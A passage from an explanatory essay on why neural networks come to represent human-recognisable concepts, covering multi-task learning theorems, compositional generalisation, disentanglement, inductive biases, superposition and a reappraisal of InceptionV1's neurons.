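Someone who knew the boundaries and the unrounded probabilities could work backwards. Φ⁻¹ turns the probabilities into 2, −1 and 0.71, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the three distances. Cᵀk is then (0.25, −0.05), and the rows of (CᵀC)⁻¹ are (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). The coordinates of the estimate are therefore:

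0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × (−0.05) = 0.2

−0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × (−0.05) = −0.1

One task would not be enough. From the first probability alone, we could work out that the first coordinate is 0.2, but not what the second is, because the points (0.2, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) would give the same probability. A second boundary parallel to the first wouldn't help, because it would measure the same coordinate again. The first two boundaries in the table are enough in principle, and the third makes the estimate more reliable if the probabilities are slightly wrong. For an imperfect classifier with independent errors, Vafidis and colleagues expect the error in the estimate to shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

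Without noise, the distances would be lost, because the three answers would be a certain yes, a certain no and a certain yes, and the point (0.4, −0.3) would give exactly the same answers. Noise makes a point near a boundary harder to classify than one far away, so the network's confidence has to depend on distance. The guarantee requires noise, but Johnston and Fusi's networks became abstract without noisy inputs, probably because enough boundaries at different angles confine a point to a small region even when every answer is a plain yes or no.

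By the theorem, an optimal classifier is certain to contain the estimate, but in a form that a linear probe could read only approximately. Networks like these usually produce a probability by passing a number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with nearly the same form as Φ. The number before the sigmoid is therefore roughly proportional to the distance k, and a weighted sum of such numbers gives roughly the right position. In the example, this sum gives (0.21, −0.10). The approximation is much less accurate far from a boundary, where a distance of 0.4 would come out as about 0.61.

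### Recurrent networks and transformers

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one time step to the next. The networks had 64 neurons and received 20 noisy measurements of a point with two factors. The team trained a linear probe on three quadrants of the square of possible points and tested it on the fourth. The median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the probe was trained on all four. A perfect average of the 20 measurements would give an R² of about 0.976, so the networks were close to the best possible result.

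LSTMs, recurrent networks with extra controls over what they retain, did better still. Small single-layer transformers built like GPT-2 did very well with only two tasks. When the researchers increased the number of factors, results were poor until there were at least as many tasks as factors. From that point on, transformers were almost perfect, while recurrent networks often improved more gradually.

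The researchers also measured the angle between the directions along which the probe read the two factors. In recurrent networks, it approached 90 degrees as the number of tasks grew well beyond the number of factors. In transformers, it was already close to 90 degrees when there were as many tasks as factors. The theorem predicts right angles when there are many random boundaries, but only for the list of sigmoid inputs, one for each task. An earlier layer could store the factors at any angle, and the output weights could correct for it. The right angles inside the recurrent networks are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not predict.

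Other experiments tested the conditions one at a time. Adding noise during training made the representations more abstract, even though the networks classified less accurately. Networks trained on three tasks with more noise could match networks trained on twelve with less. Performance stayed high when the factors were correlated during training, up to a correlation of 0.97, but fell sharply when the correlation was perfect. We should expect this drop, because if ripe fruit were always soft and unripe fruit always hard, no task could teach a network to tell ripeness from softness.

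The number of tasks mattered less than whether the network had to produce answers to all of them at once. In one experiment, the researchers gave a recurrent network a cue for which of two tasks to perform on each trial and required only that task's answer. The network used a separate set of internal states for each task, and a probe could no longer recover the two factors. Johnston and Fusi had also trained networks with the answer to only one task per example, but those networks still had to produce every answer and had no cue for which one would be used in training.

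### Which axes the network recovers

Vafidis and colleagues write that their framework "helps explain why [artificial neural networks] often arrive at human-interpretable concepts". The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because we can rotate the factors, as with the ball's brightness and size, without changing anything the network has to predict. In the worked example, the same rotation would change the estimate from (0.2, −0.1) to (0.07, 0.21) and rotate the boundaries too. Every distance and probability would stay the same, and a probe could read the original and rotated factors equally well.

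If the factors were ripeness and size, the network would represent well how fruit varies in both, but the theorem doesn't imply that ripeness would be one of the axes of that representation. In the trained recurrent networks and transformers, single neurons typically responded to both factors. Vafidis and colleagues argue that a neuron that represents a single factor isn't special. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how networks handle new inputs, but it doesn't explain why people can name the concepts that so many single neurons respond to.

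*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) gives a way to fix the axes when the factors are categories, such as red or blue, instead of quantities. The method adds a layer of neurons divided into groups. In each group, the neuron with the strongest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. The output layer uses weighted sums of these neurons' outputs to give probabilities for many tasks at once.

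The red and blue squares and circles from earlier show why this rules out mixtures. Suppose the layer has two groups of two neurons. Neither group can represent colour plus shape, because that sum has three possible values (2, 0 and −2) and a group has only two. If one group represented colour and the other represented whether the object is a "red square or blue circle", the two together would identify every object. But no weighted sum of the four neurons would give the shape, so the output layer couldn't answer questions about shape correctly. For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the only arrangement that works is colour in one group and shape in the other.

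Gutheil and colleagues proved this for any number of factors with equal numbers of categories, provided that the groups match the factors, the network predicts perfectly, and the tasks are sufficiently varied. This requires at least as many tasks as there are categories in total. The network can put the factors and their categories in any order, but it can't mix them.

Training did not always find this solution. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five networks solved the tasks perfectly, and those three recovered the factors. When the groups had more neurons than there were categories, four of five succeeded. The fifth recovered 28 of the 30 categories, but used its spare neurons to spread information about one factor over two groups. On simple coloured shapes, with a penalty to discourage such spreading, three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the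 other two missed one and three.

The researchers suggest that their theory may help explain why transformers generalise so well, since attention uses a softmax, a softer version of the winner-take-all rule. But when they replaced the strict rule with a softmax in their own experiments, there was often no clear winner in a group, and the network failed to separate the factors. Training on many tasks can fix the axes in a network designed for it, but the proof depends on strict competition, which an ordinary network lacks.

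### Who chose the tasks

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the factors and then drew straight boundaries through them. This partly builds in the result, because a network can do well on such tasks just by tracking weighted sums of the chosen factors. The tasks with randomly labelled cells used the same factors, but the networks didn't arrange their representations around them.

The tasks also determine which factors a network recovers. Johnston and Fusi predict that if an animal's tasks depend on only three of five factors, its brain will represent those three abstractly but not the other two. Vafidis and colleagues similarly expect richer tasks to produce more finely divided factors. A network trained only to separate fruit from vegetables would not need to represent ripeness, while one trained to run a greengrocer's shop might divide ripeness into firmness, colour and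 sweetness.

Training on many tasks can explain a match with human concepts only if we can also explain why those tasks depend on the factors that people name. For many networks, they do because people wrote the tasks. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that individuals who face similar everyday tasks will come to share representations, and this could also apply to a person and a network trained on human tasks. But then the match is partly due to the people who chose the tasks. A network trained on tasks that nobody performs in daily life might separate its factors just as cleanly, yet people might recognise few of them.

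### Whether predicting the next word counts as many tasks

Language models spend most of their training on what looks like a single task, predicting the next token. Vafidis and colleagues suggest an analogy in which the hidden point is the meaning of a passage, each word is a noisy measurement of it, and the next word is the answer. The analogy has some merit because, as Roeder and colleagues' equation for "cat" and "dog" showed, a model's final representation determines the relative odds of every pair of possible next words through a weighted sum. The model therefore makes thousands of graded comparisons at once, which is close to what the theorem requires.

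However, those comparisons have straight boundaries in the model's own representation, and nobody has shown that the boundaries are also straight in the space of meanings, as the theorem requires. The words of a passage are also not independent measurements of one fixed point, because each word depends on the ones before it and the meaning develops as the passage goes on. Vafidis and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

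Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, came closer to testing it by training small transformers to predict text one character at a time. The text consisted of questions and answers about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as code numbers. The seven kinds of question included how far apart two cities are and whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. The text contained no coordinates, but every answer depended on the cities' positions.

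Models trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities in different ways. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, angle questions produced a curved surface, and compass questions produced separate clusters. A linear probe could still read the coordinates from most of these models. When each model learned two or three kinds of question, the representations became much more alike, even between models that had no kind of question in common. Their average CKA similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. The models all had the same design, so the chance effect of width on CKA can't explain the rise. Accuracy can't explain it either, because most of the models trained on one kind of question also answered it well.

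In a model trained on all seven kinds of task, the directions along which the representations varied most formed a recognisable map of the world, and no probe was needed to find them. No model could learn the task about crossing lines when trained on it alone, but every model trained on it alongside another task learned it.

Each question specified its task, as in the experiment where a recurrent network represented its two tasks separately. Park's models still shared one map across their tasks, perhaps because every kind of question used the same code numbers for the cities. This is encouraging for language models, which also process the same words in many kinds of text. But Park's models were small, and the tasks again all depended on two factors that the researcher chose.

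Evidence from larger models is scarce and indirect. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that models trained on a broader set of tasks should have representations more like human brain activity. It cites Aw and Toneva, who trained language models further on summarising stories. The models' representations became more like brain activity, but the models did not get better at predicting text. However, this training added only one task and also exposed the models to more stories, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of tasks.

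Park also found that a model with a shared map doesn't always use it when learning something new. He invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. After training on questions about angles, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks, but after training on questions about distances, it could use them only for distances. Training on distance questions together with another kind also gave worse results than training on the other kind alone.

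A probe trained on the real cities made errors almost ten times as large in locating the invented cities when the further training had included distances as when it had not. The model had stored the new cities outside the internal map it used for the others. Their position in the ocean did not cause this, because a model that learned about them from the start placed them as accurately as any other city.

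## Does handling new combinations require separate concepts?

Networks often receive inputs that combine familiar properties in new ways. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten backgrounds make 10,000 combinations, and every further property with ten values multiplies this by ten. Even very large data sets leave most combinations out. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", appeared rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images.

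Suppose objects have four attributes, such as colour and shape, with ten possible values each. A network that stored each of the 10,000 combinations separately would have no basis for handling one that was missing from its training data. If it instead added one component for the colour, one for the shape and so on, it could represent every combination with 40 components. Perhaps people find separate concepts in networks because no network could handle new combinations without them.

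### Three requirements

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They place every picture on a concept grid, with one axis for each concept, such as the animal or the setting, and one position on the axis for each value, such as cat or dog. A fixed image network converts each picture into a representation. Gradient descent then trains a linear readout for each concept, using pictures from only part of the grid. The loss is cross-entropy, −log(probability given to the correct value).

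The theorem applies if the readouts meet three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some possible representation must produce exactly those answers.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted part of the grid, the readouts must be right about all of it.
- Stability: whichever permitted part the readouts learn from, they must give the same picture the same probabilities.

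The proof covers concepts with two values each, so k concepts have 2ᵏ combinations. A permitted part can be any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. It can also be a starting combination plus k others that each differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, the first option uses 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second uses 11.

If the requirements hold, every representation must be a sum:

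representation = component for the first concept's value + component for the second concept's value + …

The step between a concept's two values must also be at right angles to the step for every other concept. The team also proved that a representation with this structure meets the requirements. They conclude that a network needs the structure described by the linear representation hypothesis to handle new combinations.

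### Cats and dogs on sofas and grass

Suppose that a representation has two numbers, and that the network represents three combinations like this:

- cat on sofa: (1, 1)
- dog on sofa: (3, 1)
- cat on grass: (1, 2)

If representations are sums, changing the cat to a dog has the same effect on grass as on the sofa. The fourth combination is therefore:

dog on grass = dog on sofa + cat on grass − cat on sofa = (3, 2)

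The four points form a parallelogram, like "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" in word embeddings. This one is a rectangle, because the step from cat to dog, (2, 0), is at right angles to the step from sofa to grass, (0, 1).

When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. After training on the first three combinations, the animal readout's boundary is where the first number is 2, and the setting readout's boundary is where the second number is 1.5. Both readouts classify the dog on grass correctly. The two boundaries are the same whichever corner of the rectangle is left out.

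When the parallelogram leans, the animal readout can fail on a new combination. Suppose the step from sofa to grass is (1.5, 1), which puts the cat on grass at (2.5, 2) and the dog on grass at (4.5, 2). A straight line can still separate the cats from the dogs. But if the cat on grass is missing from training, the readout's boundary is again where the first number is 2, so it misclassifies the cat on grass as a dog.

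The general proof uses stability to show that the boundary can't depend on which combinations are missing. For each combination, some permitted training set makes it one of the points that determine the width of the gap. All cats must therefore be equally far from the animal boundary, and all dogs equally far from it on the other side. The shortest link between the two classes must then join pictures that differ only in the animal, so the step from cat to dog is the same in every setting. Changing the setting can't bring a picture closer to the animal boundary, so the step from one setting to another must be at right angles to the step from cat to dog.

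Much of the result depends on exact stability, which is an idealisation. If we move the point for the dog on grass from (3, 2) to (3.1, 2.1), the points no longer form a parallelogram. Both readouts still correctly classify whichever combination we leave out, and only their confidence varies slightly with the training set. Uselis and colleagues also constructed representations that linear readouts can classify perfectly, even though sums of components account for as little as 32% of the variation. The theorem doesn't limit how far a network could depart from the ideal structure and still get new combinations right.

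### How many concepts fit

The team also proved a limit on how many concepts a representation can hold:

number of dimensions ≥ number of concepts

Each two-valued concept needs a boundary between its values, and together the boundaries must divide the space into a region for every combination. Three concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions aren't enough. Giving a concept more values doesn't increase the number of dimensions needed, because ten sizes can lie along one line.

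This limit is compatible with superposition because the limit applies to concepts that can occur in every combination, while superposition relies on only a few features being active at once.

### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues tested how closely real networks match this structure, using CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They used three sets of images with known concepts: simple shapes, photographs of real objects and computer-generated animals. They found the component for a value such as "red" by averaging the representations of all the red pictures and subtracting the overall average. They added up the components for each picture and measured how much of the variation in the representations these sums reproduced (R²).

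They considered only the directions that trained readouts used, and rescaled the representations so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate the score. In one illustration, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts scored 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6. An untrained network always scored lower, between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the images. The additive structure is therefore real, but it leaves around half of the variation unexplained.

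To measure orthogonality, the team calculated the absolute cosine of the angle between components of different concepts, where 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained networks and 0.32 in the untrained one, so training had moved the components towards right angles. However, random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of some of these representations, would be even closer to right angles, with an average of about 0.03.

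The researchers then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Networks with a higher R² were more accurate on all three sets of images. The pattern persisted when the share used for training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where nearly every network did well. This fits the theorem, but better networks might have both a higher R² and higher accuracy for some other reason. The researchers did not make a network's representations more additive to see whether its accuracy improved.

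The theorem also doesn't explain how the structure arises, since training can't reward a network for success on combinations that it never includes. Experiments from 2025 tell us more about this. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour, and varied which combinations the networks saw. More images of the same combinations didn't help with new ones, but more values of each property and more combinations did. With little variety, the networks relied on misleading cues. With moderate variety, they learned useful features that didn't combine by addition. Their representations became additive only with high variety. The researchers proved that once a representation is additive, seeing each value in two combinations is enough for the network to handle all the rest.

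### Disentangled networks that failed

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) got results that seem to contradict the theorem. They trained variational autoencoders to redraw pictures, then tested the networks on combinations missing from training. In the easiest test, they left out one small group of similar pictures, such as small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. In a harder one, they left out every picture with a square on the right, though the networks saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

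The networks generally passed the easy test and failed the hard one, however well they disentangled the factors. On the hard test, entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Even a decoder (the part that draws the picture) trained on the true factors instead of learned ones couldn't draw the missing combinations.

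Montero and colleagues then gave a network a task that required combining properties from two pictures. The network became highly disentangled, but its error on the hard test was 346, compared with 50 in training. They suggest that disentanglement may be necessary for this kind of generalisation but not sufficient.

That suggestion is compatible with the claim that networks must have an additive structure to succeed, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that this structure guarantees success. The difference comes from the tasks. The readouts in the theorem only have to identify the shape and the position, which is easy when the representation keeps them separate. A decoder has to produce the pixels of a square on the right, which are not the sum of some pixels for "square" and others for "right". *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, investigated whether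 the failures came from encoding the new combinations or from drawing them. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), it found that highly disentangled models can still fail when factors interact.

The two teams also measured different properties. Montero and colleagues' score, like the measures of Maziarka and colleagues, is high only if each factor has its own coordinate. The theorem doesn't require this, so some of the networks that Montero's team classed as entangled may already have had the structure it describes.

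Other evidence on disentanglement is mixed. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that two of the main negative studies used only variational autoencoders that store each factor as a single number. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites other studies in which disentanglement helped in specific settings, and describes the question as open.

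### Who chooses the grid

The theorem starts from a grid that people chose, so it can't explain why the grid's concepts are human ones. We could divide the red and blue squares and circles from earlier by colour and shape, or by colour and whether each object is a "red square or blue circle". Either pair of properties identifies every object, so both give valid grids.

Suppose that a network represents each object as a colour component plus a shape component, and that a readout for the odd category learns from three objects. The red square is in the category, and the red circle and blue square are not. The blue circle is also in the category, but the readout wrongly excludes it because it lies on the far side of those two objects from the red square. A network could succeed on the odd grid by having a component for the odd category instead of one for shape, but it would then fail on the ordinary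 grid, and no network can meet the requirements on both.

The theorem therefore gives reason to expect human concepts only where those concepts are the properties that recombine. There is some reason to think they often are, since painting a square changes whether it belongs to the odd category but doesn't change its shape. However, this argument depends on facts about the world that the theorem doesn't supply.

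Even on the ordinary grid, the concepts need separate directions but not separate neurons. The earlier network, whose two neurons mix colour and shape, meets the requirements because changing red to blue always adds (−2, −2), changing a square to a circle always adds (−2, 2), and these two changes are at right angles. The theorem about training on many tasks also doesn't require each concept to have its own neuron.

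A grid of single objects also leaves out the problem of tracking which property belongs to which object. If a representation only adds up concepts, a red square beside a blue circle has the same representation as a blue square beside a red circle. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained simple networks to predict CLIP's representations of two-object scenes from lists of the objects' properties. For objects missing from training, the predictions usually preserved which colours and shapes were present. But when the team used the predicted image representations to identify whole objects, accuracy never exceeded 20%.

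When the team trained transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, the models avoided this failure, learning to recognise unseen objects once they had seen enough others. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to almost perfect when the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. Sums of components could account for this ability only when products of components were added. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also allows concepts to interact in more complex ways than addition. In its example, someone who has seen a chicken eating rice can imagine a peacock doing the same.

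## Do architecture and gradient descent favour concepts people recognise?

The theorem of Uselis and colleagues describes networks that already handle new combinations, but many other networks would fit the same training data equally well. Inductive biases determine which of these networks training finds. These biases come both from the architecture, which makes certain functions easy to build, and from gradient descent, which reaches some solutions sooner than others.

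A bias can influence whether a network represents a concept at all, or only how the network arranges the concepts it has. The two networks for coloured shapes both represent colour and shape, but a person could interpret the individual neurons in only one of them. Most of the proposed biases concern the arrangement.

### Simple functions first

Simplicity is the main exception. Suppose a single neuron receives an object's colour and shape, coded as 1 for red or square and −1 for blue or circle, and answers yes when:

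w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape + b > 0

There are 16 ways to sort the four objects into yes and no. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random from the same bell curve, centred on 0, the neuron sorts the objects in each way with these probabilities:

| What the answer depends on | Example | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | Always yes | 2 | 10.8% |
| One property | Red | 4 | 10.8% |
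| Both, with one object singled out | Red square | 8 | 4.4% |
| Whether the two codes match | Red square or blue circle | 2 | 0% |

A single neuron can't compute the odd category in the last row, because no straight line separates red squares and blue circles from the other two objects. A network needs another layer to compute it.

This apparent preference for human concepts depends on how the input is encoded. If the neuron's two inputs were the object's colour and whether it is a "red square or blue circle", the neuron could compute that category from one input but couldn't compute "square". With photographs, the inputs are pixels, and neither category is a simple function of them.

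Training can also favour simple functions early on. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement early in training. The network learned functions that a linear classifier couldn't match only later. Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, which learn strong modes before weak ones, show one way this order can arise.

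Networks and people can find different things simple. Suppose 20 lights are each on or off at random. The rule "an odd number of lights are on" is easy to state, but it is uncorrelated with the state of any single light, so gradient descent has almost no signal to start from. A network can easily learn a weighted sum of the lights with 20 arbitrary weights, though nobody could describe that sum usefully in words.

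A preference for simplicity can even prevent a familiar concept from forming. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs. One class always had a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks relied on the digit, which was the simpler feature. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, although the cars and trucks were still there.

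So simplicity helps explain why networks learn some features rather than others, but it leads them to human concepts only when those concepts are also the easiest way to compute the answer from the input.

### Straight directions from predicting the next word

Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, propose that gradient descent leads models to represent concepts as straight directions. Liu and colleagues derived a similar result by assuming only that a model predicts perfectly. But that assumption constrains only the parts of a representation that affect predictions. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent also promotes linearity in the other parts.

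They study a simplified part of next-word prediction in which the representations of the passages stay fixed and only the weights for each word change. As in Roeder and colleagues' equation for "cat" and "dog", the choice between "king" and "queen" depends on:

(g(queen) − g(king)) · f(passage)

This number should be positive for passages that call for a female word and negative for those that call for a male one. If some direction separates the two groups of passages perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss a little more, so the weights never stop growing. As with the readouts for cats and dogs, the difference between the two words turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. That direction depends on the passages, not the words, so the step from "man" to "woman" turns towards it too if the same passages separate that pair.

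For example, suppose the female passages are at (1, 0.5) and the male ones at (−1, 0.5). The two groups differ most along (1, 0). Before training, the step from "king" to "queen" might be (0.3, 0.8) and the step from "man" to "woman" (0.2, −0.5). These two steps are nearly 140 degrees apart. Training increases the first number in each step and shrinks the second towards 0. Once the first numbers reach 8, the steps are less than 10 degrees apart.

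The process is slow, however. With one passage of each kind and a step size of 0.1, the first number takes about 15,000 steps to reach 8, and nearly three times as many to reach 9. The process also needs passages that leave no doubt about the right word, and most passages leave some.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out what happens when several words can follow the same passage. Suppose that "mat" follows a passage 60% of the time and "sofa" 30% of the time. If the model has enough freedom to fit the data exactly, gradient descent sets the difference between their scores to log(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.69. In these cases the word frequencies in the text determine the difference, so less depends on the optimiser.

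Both analyses begin with fixed representations of the passages, but a real network has to learn them. Jiang and colleagues argue that when a network learns the representations of passages and words together, gradient descent tends to align them. The direction that distinguishes female from male passages would then match the direction from "king" to "queen". They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on simulated data and in the language model Llama-2.

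If they are right, gradient descent helps to explain why linear probes work so well. It doesn't explain why the concepts are human ones, since any property that separated the passages as cleanly would also be represented as a direction, whether or not people had a name for it. And because a direction can involve thousands of neurons, the theory doesn't explain why any single neuron would be readable.

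### Why neurons can be special

If a network only multiplied and added, its neurons would be arbitrary axes, because each layer could undo any rotation of the previous layer's outputs. Activation functions remove this freedom because they act on each neuron separately. The most common one in older networks, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

We can mix the activations (1, −1) as we mixed the ball's brightness and size, by adding and subtracting them and dividing by √2. If we mix first and then apply ReLU, we get (0, 1.41). If we apply ReLU first and then mix, we get (0.71, 0.71). The order matters, so the neurons' own axes differ from all the others. No such function acts on each coordinate of a language model's residual stream as it passes from layer to layer. This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that single coordinates of BERT's final representation were no more meaningful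 than random directions.

The choice of activation function also changes what a network learns from the same data. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, in networks with one hidden layer. The tasks varied in how closely the arrangement of the inputs matched that of the correct answers. Tanh networks tended to arrange their representations like the answers, while ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the raw inputs.

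The researchers traced the difference to the shape of ReLU, which is flat on one side and keeps rising on the other. This shape leads each neuron to specialise in one region of the inputs. When the answers depended on only a few factors, tanh networks separated those factors better. Data and tasks alone therefore don't determine how a network arranges its concepts, at least in networks this small.

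### The cost of mixing two factors

Breaking the symmetry makes individual neurons special, but it doesn't by itself give each one a single meaning. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) showed that neurons can gain single meanings if their activations are also never negative and training penalises high activations and large weights. Brain cells roughly meet both conditions, because they can't fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy.

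The ball from earlier shows why these conditions discourage mixing. Let its brightness and size each be spread evenly between −1 and 1. To keep every activation at 0 or above, the network has to add a constant to each neuron. It could use separate neurons:

brightness + 1 and size + 1

or mixed ones:

(brightness + size) ÷ √2 + √2 and (brightness − size) ÷ √2 + √2

The mixed neurons need a larger constant, because a small, dark ball pushes both factors in the first neuron down at once. If the cost is the average of the two squared activations added together, it comes to:

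| Balls that occur | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, with brightness and size independent | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| All combinations, but brighter balls tend to be larger | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| No ball that is extreme in both brightness and size | 2.33 | 1.33 |

In the last row, the distances of brightness and size from 0 never add up to more than 1. If activations could be negative, neither arrangement would need a constant, and the table would show the same value for both in every row.

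Whittington and colleagues proved that in linear networks, separate neurons are the most efficient arrangement when the factors are independent. The second row suggests that independence isn't necessary. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell and colleagues worked out exactly when a linear autoencoder gives factors separate neurons. It does so if the combinations of values that occur are spread out enough, even if the factors are correlated. This depends mostly on whether the factors' extreme values occur together, because those determine how large the constants have to be. The researchers also confirmed predictions of the theory in nonlinear networks.

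This explanation of readable neurons is better than most because it predicts when a neuron should mix several factors as well as when it should represent only one. It also removes the serious objection that the factors people name are rarely independent. Large animals tend to be heavy, for example, but a network could still represent size and weight in separate neurons if the data include enough large, light animals and small, heavy ones.

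A penalty on the readout can have a similar effect. Vafidis and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lachapelle and colleagues that training on many tasks separates the factors if each task depends on only a few of them and the penalty encourages the network to use few features per task. If a task depends only on brightness, a network with mixed neurons gets a larger penalty because it has to read two neurons instead of one.

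It is less clear how well these conditions describe ordinary networks. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative. Developers often penalise large weights, but less often penalise activity. Neurons in most recent language models don't meet the first condition, because the up value can make their activations strongly negative. On this theory, neurons in an old image classifier should be more readable than those in a new language model. Yet researchers have recently reported very high figures for language models too, so something else must contribute.

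### When features outnumber neurons

All these theories assume that there are enough neurons to go round. If there are too few, superposition predicts shared neurons that people can't read. Researchers at Anthropic studied it in 2022 with a toy network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the list, Wᵀ expands it again, and b adjusts each output. In the smallest case, two features have to fit into one number. Each is independently active a fraction p of the time, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network could keep the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, with an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4 for the second.

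Or it could store both by recording only their difference:

stored number = first feature − second feature

A positive number means the first feature is active, and a negative number means the second is. This works perfectly unless both are active, in which case they partly cancel. This cancelling, called interference, gives an average error of p²/3.

| How often each feature is active | Error from keeping one | Error from storing both |
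|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 |

Storing both features is better whenever each is active less than 4/7 of the time (about 57%). The advantage is much greater for rare features, because they are hardly ever active at the same time. A feature is best paired with one that never appears alongside it, whatever the two mean. On this view, we should expect a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and we can't infer anything about the network's concept of cats from the pairing.

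The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to real networks only if they face the same trade-off. In this simple version, the stored number can be negative and passes through no activation function, so it resembles a coordinate of the residual stream more than an MLP neuron. That fits the view of Linsefors, who expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She adds that a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up to the toy model, notes that the original study also left out overfitting, because it gave the networks endless data and too little capacity to fit it.

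A neuron with several meanings is also poor evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such a neuron can arise. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may build representations without separate features. The network that mixes colour and shape is an example of the first, since its two neurons are enough to represent two properties without superposition.

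### What went wrong in InceptionV1

Researchers first took superposition seriously partly because of evidence from InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped find that evidence, now thinks they misread it. In one circuit from 2019, a car feature seemed to spread over a group of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah assumed that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. When he re-examined the circuit, he found no later neuron that uses the combination.

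*推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes his new interpretation, in which the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera head-on and looks symmetrical, as many photographed dogs and cars do. The training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, so images generated to activate the neurons as strongly as possible showed dogs.

New evidence also supports his claim that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, DeepTech深科技, reports that fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water activate the neuron strongly, while rounded shapes tend to suppress it. We would not expect this pattern if the neuron simply detected cats or cars.

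Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The likeliest reason is what he calls overflow in the later layers. Each layer of InceptionV1 has to carry forward everything that later layers will use, so its neurons have to preserve old features as well as compute new ones. According to DeepTech, the new network is a ConvNeXt, an image classifier with residual connections. These let information that a layer doesn't need pass straight through, like the residual stream of a language model.

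If the result is right, data and size can't explain the messy neurons in the original. But a ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many ways besides its residual connections, so the comparison doesn't show that those connections made the difference. These differences also make "retraining InceptionV1" a loose description, and DeepTech says the two networks are only similar in size.

Inspection tools also improved, and Leiphone reports that the new ones made even the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable. Better tools can't explain everything, because Cammarata still finds messy deep layers when he retrains the original architecture. But a fair comparison would score both architectures with the same tools.

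The tests on people by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also conflict with this. Several of the newer image models they tested had residual connections, and none was easier to understand than InceptionV1. They sampled units from each model instead of concentrating on the last layer, so both results could be true. But if modern architecture makes a network readable throughout, as Cammarata says, their participants should have found the newer models at least somewhat easier to understand.

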